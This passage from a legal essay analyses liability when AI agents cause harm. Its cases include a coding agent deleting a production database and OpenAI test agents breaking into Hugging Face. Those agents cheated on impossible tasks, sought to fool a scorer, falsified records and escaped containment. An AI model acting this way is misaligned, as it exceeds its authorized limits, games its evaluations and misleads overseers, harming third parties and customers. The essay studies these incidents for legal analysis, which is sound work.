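Railway looks the most exposed to liability. Its dashboard already delayed the deletion of a volume for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days, which suggests that the precaution took little work. Like Waymo's software update, that later change would usually not count as proof of a defect. But the dashboard's delay existed before the incident, so PocketOS could offer it as a reasonable alternative design. Railway's best reply is that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests immediately, and that the customer had left a powerful token where an agent could find it.

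PocketOS's argument against Anysphere would be that Cursor should have blocked the command until a person approved it. Cursor had given the model a rule against destructive actions, but Crane points out that such rules are only advice and do not physically prevent anything. The earlier failures he lists would help show that Anysphere could have foreseen this one. Anysphere could answer that no filter recognises every destructive request to every outside service.

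A claim against Anthropic would be harder to win. PocketOS would have to show that the model had a tendency to take such steps, that Anthropic should have discovered this tendency, and that a better-trained model would probably have stopped to ask. Repeated tests of the model could provide some of that evidence. For a defect claim, the court would also have to accept that a model is a product when it is used through another company's tool.

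Incidents after April cannot show what Anthropic could foresee then, but they will make it hard for developers in later cases to argue that nobody could foresee an agent deleting the wrong files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes two such incidents. In September, Anthropic's coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds after a user had told it to change only a test copy. It had misread where one folder ended and another began. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after he asked it to renumber pages.

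PocketOS would have to answer for its own carelessness, both to the rental firms and, under comparative fault, in any tort claim it brought. Crane can fairly easily be excused for not knowing what the token could do if Railway never made that clear, but it is harder to excuse PocketOS for holding its customers' bookings with no usable backup of its own from the previous three months.

### The economic loss rule

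The economic loss rule is a further obstacle to these negligence and defect claims. Under this rule, a person generally cannot recover in tort for a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not follow from an injury or from damage to their property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable in tort when a product damages only itself. The buyer must rely on the contract, where the parties could have bargained over that risk.

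The rule also affects people who had no chance to bargain. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost trade after a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. The court worried that such claims would have no clear limit, since every business that loses customers also buys less from others.

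If a fire had destroyed PocketOS's own servers, the company could have claimed for the servers and the income it lost as a result. American courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. PocketOS's claim is weaker because Railway recovered the data, so most of the remaining loss is working time and disrupted business. The photographer whose archive is gone for good has a better argument that she lost property.

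The economic loss rule and the terms of service together leave few grounds for a claim. PocketOS has a contract with Anysphere, but the contract may cap its recovery at a trivial sum. The rental firms may not be bound by the cap, but they have to show that the economic loss rule does not bar their claims.

One way around it is negligent misrepresentation, which lets a claimant recover financial loss from someone who carelessly gave false information, if the claimant reasonably relied on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian chatbot case, is an example. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his tickets. Another page of the website said he could not. Air Canada argued that he should have checked that page, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have trusted one part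 of the site over another.

The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The airline was liable for its own carelessness, not for a wrong committed by the chatbot. As a small-claims decision, it binds no other court. It would help PocketOS only if Crane had relied on a false statement, and Cursor's claim that its guardrails "can stop" destructive actions is a fairly weak promise.

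### Why software is not an employee

Suppose Anysphere had sent PocketOS a human programmer who guessed what a command would do and deleted the database. Anysphere would be vicariously liable for the programmer's carelessness in the course of the job, even if it had hired and supervised the programmer with perfect care. The usual justification is that an employer directs the work, profits from it and can insure against its risks.

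All of that is also true of a company that sells or uses an agent. But an employer answers only for a wrong that a person committed, and software is not a legal person. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude told the professor that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". Those words could be the basis of a claim against the employer if a human employee had written them, but when an agent writes them, the claimant must still show that a company was careless. If every company took reasonable care, the victim of an agent's slip may recover nothing, even though the employer could have been liable if a human had made the same slip. Several bills would extend employer-style liability to AI for this reason.

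Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, leads to a similar result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, though a company may still be bound by a purchase it authorised its software to make. PYMNTS also mentions a court that let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The defendant in that case was Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages.

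### What California's AB 316 changes

Anysphere and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a court could well apply California law, including AB 316. Under that statute, neither company could defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the database on its own initiative. Each could still argue that:

- nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the agent would search unrelated files for a token;
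- the deletion would not have happened if Railway's API had required confirmation;
- PocketOS was at fault for leaving the token in a readable file.

The first of these arguments is close to the one the statute forbids, since the agent's conduct was surprising because nobody had told it to act that way. But PocketOS can answer a foreseeability defence with earlier incidents and test results, which would have been irrelevant if the defence were simply that the agent acted autonomously.

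AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new claim, so PocketOS would still have to prove its case and deal with the liability cap. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent, so it could probably still argue that the agent acted autonomously, but that would not address the complaint about its API.

### The Federal Trade Commission's view

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, takes a position similar to that of AB 316. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes Ferguson's argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails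 later showed that it had done what it was told.

Ferguson's factual claim fails in the PocketOS case. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. Ferguson's conclusion can still hold, because people chose the model, stored the token and built an API that required no confirmation.

His remarks are not law, and his record suggests a narrower position than they might imply. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because he thought a tool's potential for misuse did not by itself make its maker liable. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that standard, the FTC would have more reason to investigate whether Cursor's guardrails worked as advertised than to pursue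 Anysphere for the deletion itself.

### Yao's three categories

Tort law still has to divide responsibility among the companies. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing it by comparing the user's plan with the agent's steps. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product liability applies. In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In *autonomous drift*, the agent departs from the user's goal, as when a companion chatbot moves by itself towards encouraging self-harm.

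Yao then borrows rules about human workers. A client who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to them is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. So when an agent pursues a user's goal by harmful means, Yao would look first to whoever built or deployed it without adequate limits. Yao compares drift to an employee abandoning the job for purposes of his own, which ends the employer's liability. In that case, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

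PocketOS is not among Yao's cases, but it fits collaborative planning better than drift, even though drift includes risky actions taken without confirmation. Yao sorts cases by whether the log connects the harmful step to the user's goal, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without approval. A connected but unauthorised step belongs to collaborative planning. Deleting the volume was a drastic way to fix a credential problem, but it was still an attempt to complete the task. That points towards Anysphere, which gave the model its tools, although PocketOS's handling of the token would count against PocketOS.

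The comparison with human workers has a weakness. When a contractor is careless or an employee abandons the job, the victim can still sue that person. If the user of a software agent is released from liability, the victim has nobody to sue unless the law makes the developer liable, and neither of the borrowed rules does that. Yao's practical proposals are more persuasive. They would require agents to get confirmation before irreversible actions and companies to keep tamper-evident logs. A court could hold missing records against a company.

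Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that negligence and product liability need only targeted adjustments. He thinks developers should bear most of the responsibility because they are usually best placed to prevent harm, while users should be responsible for risks they understood. He would also extend a rule from medical malpractice that awards damages in proportion to the chance that better care would have prevented the harm. If a safer design would have prevented a third of an agent's wrongful deletions, the photographer could recover a third of her loss, instead of nothing under the ordinary rule.

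The two positions are closer than they sound, since Yao also relies on existing doctrine and mainly offers a way to apply it. Herbosch's position is more convincing on the PocketOS facts. A court doesn't need a theory of joint planning to ask why Railway's API deleted data immediately when its dashboard kept deleted data for 48 hours. But neither approach would remove the liability cap in Cursor's terms or make a weekend of lost business count as property damage, and those obstacles could defeat the claim even if a court found that every company had been careless.

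## The attack on Hugging Face and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was a bystander, unlike PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent that deleted its database. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He can win on either claim without proving what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that either if it sued for negligence, its most obvious claim.

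### The evaluation and the attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

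The benchmark's developers had unintentionally made an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible, because the specified weakness gave no way of reaching the flag. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from one shared repository. On the evening of July 8, an agent discovered that it could leave messages there and asked for help. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the repository to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

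On July 10, one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Agents got into the company's servers early the next day, and hundreds left their tasks to join in. About 700 took part in all. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

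### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their logs. Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They had inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would reject any flag obtained that way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

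The evidence of motive is the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so Hugging Face's version may be roughly right.

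Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Such reservations rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried.

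The investigators had unusual access to OpenAI, spending six days at its offices, examining about 1,300 transcripts and speaking with nine of its researchers. But they could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could redact anything it had not already made public. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge in a footnote that they were also under pressure because they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

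For a lawyer, the report's main limitation is its scope. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but only indirect evidence of whether OpenAI was careless.

### California's complaint

California Attorney General Bonta's main allegations are about OpenAI's conduct. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it builds into its public products. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to OpenAI,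 it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

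California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, a statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. In *State Farm v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court said the statute imposes strict liability and does not require proof that the defendant meant to injure anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own policies. He can try to prove that from OpenAI's public statements and its monitoring records. The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face do not affect whether those statements were misleading.

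The gap between 80 incidents and 27 looks bad for OpenAI, but its value as evidence depends on how serious the incidents were and whether OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. "Losing control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a hospital's records.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The classic examples are a blocked highway and a polluted river. The defendant's motive matters little, because the court is mainly concerned with the danger and who created it. The defendant's knowledge can matter more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was harmful. Under that precedent, Bonta may have to prove that OpenAI knew its testing was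 dangerous, as he alleges, but he would not have to prove anything about the agents' aims.

The harder part of the nuisance claim is identifying the public right. The agents broke into one private company's servers, and OpenAI can argue that this is a private wrong that ended in July. Bonta answers that the danger continues for everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, because OpenAI is still testing such models. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance to the sale of lawful products. Florida has also pleaded public nuisance against OpenAI, in a suit over ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this approach unusual. California's claim is closer to the traditional cases than Florida's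 because it concerns a dangerous activity that spilled onto other people's property, not the sale of a product.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants it to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to

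80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count differently, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, in a case where the trial judge had counted misleading communications one by one. Even so, an order that dictated how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would probably affect the company more than any penalty.

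OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so the allegations were still untested in early December.

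### A negligence claim by Hugging Face

The attorney general can sue for unfair competition without showing that anyone lost money, but Hugging Face would have to prove every element of negligence, including its own losses.

Duty is fairly easy to establish. In California, a defendant generally owes ordinary care to anyone its own conduct puts at risk. OpenAI launched these agents, chose their task and ran the network they escaped from. If strangers had hacked Hugging Face instead, OpenAI would have had no duty to step in.

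The economic loss rule could cause more trouble. Hugging Face's costs presumably came mostly from investigating the attack and securing its systems, and a court might call that a purely financial loss. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers, because they neither damaged the machines nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel did, because the agents ran their own code on its servers and spread through its internal systems, and a company can't safely keep using a server in that condition. But the law is unsettled on whether that counts as property damage.

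The most useful evidence on breach is what happened in the two weeks before the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that on June 26 agents gained full administrator access to the shared repository, where they were already leaving one another messages. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, switched to a fresh copy of the repository, and approved a restart on July 7.

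OpenAI can say that it acted as a careful company would, because it stopped when it found a hole and continued only after closing it. But agents did not need administrator access to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues explain that the basic permissions for installing software were enough. The new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first ones starting.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the earlier messages before July 7. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both possibilities. If staff read the messages and restarted the tests anyway, OpenAI may have been reckless. If they overlooked the messages, OpenAI was negligent only if a reasonable investigation would have found them. OpenAI has since said it found that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but its fault depends partly on when it found this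 out.

Hand's formula helps sort the possible precautions. Giving each of tens of thousands of agents its own repository might have been expensive. An alarm for unusual activity in the shared repository would have been cheap and had plenty to detect, since 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty, might also have cost little, provided OpenAI knew about them. Switching off the filters was more defensible, because an agent that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can hack. But switching them off raised the probability of harm, and therefore the amount OpenAI should have been willing to spend on containment.

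California courts can find a harm foreseeable even if hardly anyone could have predicted its details, such as agents raiding a dataset platform to study a check that OpenAI wasn't running. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the state's Supreme Court said that judges deciding on duty should ask whether the general category of conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred. Here the conduct was testing agents on hacking, with their filters off and a route to the internet, and the harm was a break-in at somebody else's computers. That kind of harm seems foreseeable. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", but a company can foresee an accident that has never happened before, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

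Pusateri's reply may even hurt OpenAI on this point, because if every major lab had identified the problem, the company could hardly have been unaware of it. But he was speaking in November, and a court would judge OpenAI by what it should have known in July. Likewise, of the 80 losses of control, only those that OpenAI knew about or should have discovered before the attack could have put it on notice.

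The agents' motive would help Hugging Face here. An agent that cheats because it can't complete its task is much easier to predict and guard against than one that attacks a company for no apparent reason, particularly if OpenAI had seen its models cheat on tests before.

The case for causation looks strong. The agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from a network with no route to the internet. Better monitoring would probably also have prevented the attack, since nearly 35 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the discovery of the credentials, and another 19 before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still blame whoever left the credentials exposed, and it could argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security should reduce the damages.

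### Inferring negligence from the accident

Hugging Face would have had a much harder case if nobody had published an investigation. Tort law has a doctrine for claimants who lack evidence of what happened inside the defendant's business, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the judges held that he didn't have to, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

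California courts apply the doctrine on three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it, and the claimant's voluntary action must not have caused it. If the claimant establishes these, the defendant must produce evidence that it was careful or that something else caused the accident. The jury then weighs that evidence and may still infer negligence.

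Casey proposes using this doctrine for robots in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019). When a robot causes the kind of accident that suggests carelessness, he would let the court infer negligence and leave the company to rebut that inference. This could help victims who have no evidence beyond their injury, since the company usually holds the design documents and recordings.

OpenAI had the necessary control, since it ran the agents, their network and the records of both. Hugging Face did nothing voluntary to bring the attack on itself, even if its security had weaknesses. It is harder to establish that such attacks ordinarily result from negligence, because nobody has as much experience with large groups of agents as with barrels, and other organisations have had escapes too. Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems during security exercises, and models in British government tests tried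 to hack third parties.

Suppose laboratories run 1,000 hacking tests, 900 of them carefully and 100 carelessly. If agents escape in 1% of the careful tests and 5% of the careless ones, the careful tests produce 9 escapes and the careless ones produce 5. An escape is more likely to have come from a careful test, so a jury should not infer negligence from the escape alone, even though carelessness makes an escape five times as likely. If agents instead escape in 20% of the careless tests, those tests produce 20 of the 29 escapes, and the inference is reasonable.

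Nobody has reliable figures of this kind. The incidents at other organisations don't provide them, because they could mean either that escapes happen even at careful laboratories or that several laboratories have been careless. The misconfiguration at Anthropic, for instance, is little evidence that escapes happen despite every precaution. For now, the doctrine suits simpler accidents better. If an agent that doesn't need internet access attacks a stranger's website, a jury can reasonably infer that someone set up its network badly.

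Casey's proposal would most help a small business that finds traces of an agent in its server logs and can learn nothing more from the agent's developer. Hugging Face has direct evidence about the outage, the restart and the lack of an effective alarm, so it would do better to rely on that.

### Common practice as a defence

Pusateri's remark about "every major AI lab" resembles the old defence that a defendant was no worse than the rest of its industry. Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula for negligence, ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that this was not a complete defence. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The owners pointed out that most tug companies did not supply radios. Hand held them liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may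 have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Common practice still counts as evidence. If every competent laboratory isolates its tests in a certain way, a jury may infer that anything stricter costs too much or doesn't work. Common practice counts for more in medical malpractice, since courts have traditionally let the profession set its own standard. AI developers have a weak claim to the same deference. Their practices are only a few years old, and competing companies may all skip the same precaution because none wants to release its models later than the others.

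OpenAI's reply also does not describe a common practice. Tug owners in 1932 could at least show what equipment other tugs carried. Other laboratories' trouble with misaligned agents proves only that they share the problem. OpenAI would have to show how those laboratories isolated and monitored hacking tests in July 2026. If their precautions were stricter, the comparison would count against OpenAI. Its internal policies, which Bonta alleges it failed to follow, might also count against it. Breaking its own rules does not automatically make a company negligent, but the rules suggest that the company considered the precautions worthwhile and feasible.

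The defence is most persuasive if no affordable precaution would have worked. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this possibility and suggests that AI companies and their customers must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. A court could in principle call it negligent to run such a test at all, but courts seldom condemn a whole activity in that way, and this one has an obvious benefit because a developer needs to know how well a model can hack before releasing it. A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution would then owe nothing, and Hugging Face would have to bear the loss.

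## Whose state of mind counts when software acts alone

Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving what OpenAI's agents wanted, but some legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. These include the rules on fraud, most serious crimes, and taking advantage of a mistake one knows the other side has made. When software acts with no human watching, a court applying such a rule has to decide whose mind to examine. The best-known answer comes from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades that computer programs made overnight.

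### A trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the list of open orders shrank.

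B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program on the exchange. The program calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange's list and could not run if the list was empty. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed almost all of it, had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 19 the thin list led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the market price would have brought it about 12 bitcoin.

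Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

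### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges considered the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program. The program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it did only what he had written. The judges therefore asked whether, when he wrote it, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake, leave the program running and keep the profit.

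Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and his main aims were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The trial judge had found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. The majority also doubted that the two customers had been mistaken about a term of the contract, because their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

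### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen answered that question himself when he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance argued that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular failure or believe that every trade at his price would result from a mistake. In an ordinary sale, a court considers the state of the market at the time, and Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason to ignore it because two computers had made the deal.

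The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so it would be artificial to imagine that they had a final chance to do so.

Mance's view seems fairer on these facts. The trades were easy to reverse, and nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. But he relied on those facts, which limits how far his test could help the victims of AI agents. It would help a firm whose agent agreed overnight to pay $10,000 for an ordinary office chair, because the seller would have to give up a windfall. It would do little for the photographer whose archive an agent deleted. Anyone who learned of the deletion would know immediately that something had gone wrong, but nobody gained anything they could return. To win damages for negligence, she has to show what someone should have foreseen before the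 deletion.

### Why the majority's answer strains for a trained model

The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley commented that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits itself. A trained model normally does set such limits itself.

The judges used "deterministic" for two properties of B2C2's program. It was repeatable, and it did what its programmer had told it to do. A neural network can have the first property without the second. If an engineer switches off the randomness in a language model's choices, the model will give much the same response to the same input every time, but nobody wrote that response. The court could ask Boonen why he had chosen 10 bitcoin, but presumably nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude should delete a storage volume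 when a credential fails to match, so a court would have no one to ask about that decision.

It is also unclear who counts as the programmer of such a model. Hundreds of people may have collected its training data, designed its rewards and tested it, while another company may have written its instructions and given it tools. Each may know something relevant without anyone knowing enough to foresee the harm.

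The majority's rule about when a person's knowledge counts is more useful than its choice of person. If a developer sees its agent delete the wrong files in tests and releases it anyway, or a deployer finds such deletions in its logs and leaves the agent running, it has the kind of later knowledge that the majority would count. A court would then ask what people knew about the model's tendencies, which is close to asking whether they were reckless, and it can look for evidence in emails and test reports.

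### Judging conduct instead of minds

The main alternative to looking for a state of mind is to apply an objective standard, which compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. In a 2024 essay, the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They worried that people could use AI to escape liability wherever the law requires intent, and proposed holding the people and organisations behind the programs to objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care or a presumption that they intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

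Courts have long judged people by what a reasonable person would do or understand. Rane (2024) discusses several examples in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a neighbour repeatedly warned a man that his haystack was a fire hazard, and the man said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned the neighbour's cottages. The court held the man to the standard of a prudent person, regardless of what he had honestly believed. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced an offer to sell a farm, although the seller said he had been joking, because the buyer could reasonably have taken him seriously. Rane expects disputes about AI to depend similarly on how a reasonable person could have interpreted a model's words and actions, not on its hidden intent.

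The outcome depends largely on whether the court compares the company's conduct or the agent's with a reasonable person's. If it is the company's, the claim is ordinary negligence. If it is the agent's, and the company has to pay whenever the agent falls short, the company is in the position of an employer. PocketOS would probably win on the second approach without having to prove that anyone could have built a better guardrail, because a reasonable engineer would have checked what the volume held before deleting it. Rane would not let erratic behaviour excuse either a model or its "human handlers", a position consistent with both approaches.

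Objective standards are less help where the law requires a guilty mind. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the driver was distracted, so there were grounds for the charge. But Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use the case in *Operational Agency* to argue that blame may fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system.

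### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to "look through" an AI system to the choices of the people behind it. They do not think the system has a guilty mind or should become a legal person. They propose that courts look for evidence of human fault in the system's features, using its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care.

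The court would find the system's goals in technical records, such as its fine-tuning examples or its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. If a developer rewarded a model for getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. If the goal was to "maximize user engagement at all costs" and the model produced harmful content, the evidence would point more towards recklessness or negligence.

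Mukherjee and Chang compare this with the way courts establish what a corporation knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. This would solve the problem of knowledge being spread among a model's hundreds of programmers, but it could punish a developer for a state of mind that nobody had. Suppose one engineer knows that an agent searches for passwords when it gets stuck, and another knows that a customer keeps passwords in files the agent can read. The company "knows" that the agent will find them, although no one has put the two facts together. Failing to share the information may well have been careless, but calling the result intentional is much harder to justify, especially if punitive damages or a conviction would follow.

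The objection is weakest when the court relies on something people wrote. A reward function is fair evidence of what its designers wanted, but the trained system's behaviour is worse evidence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. The agent learned to run to the end of the level, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Anyone who inferred the researchers' purpose from this behaviour would have concluded that they didn't care about the coin, although collecting it was the goal of the game.

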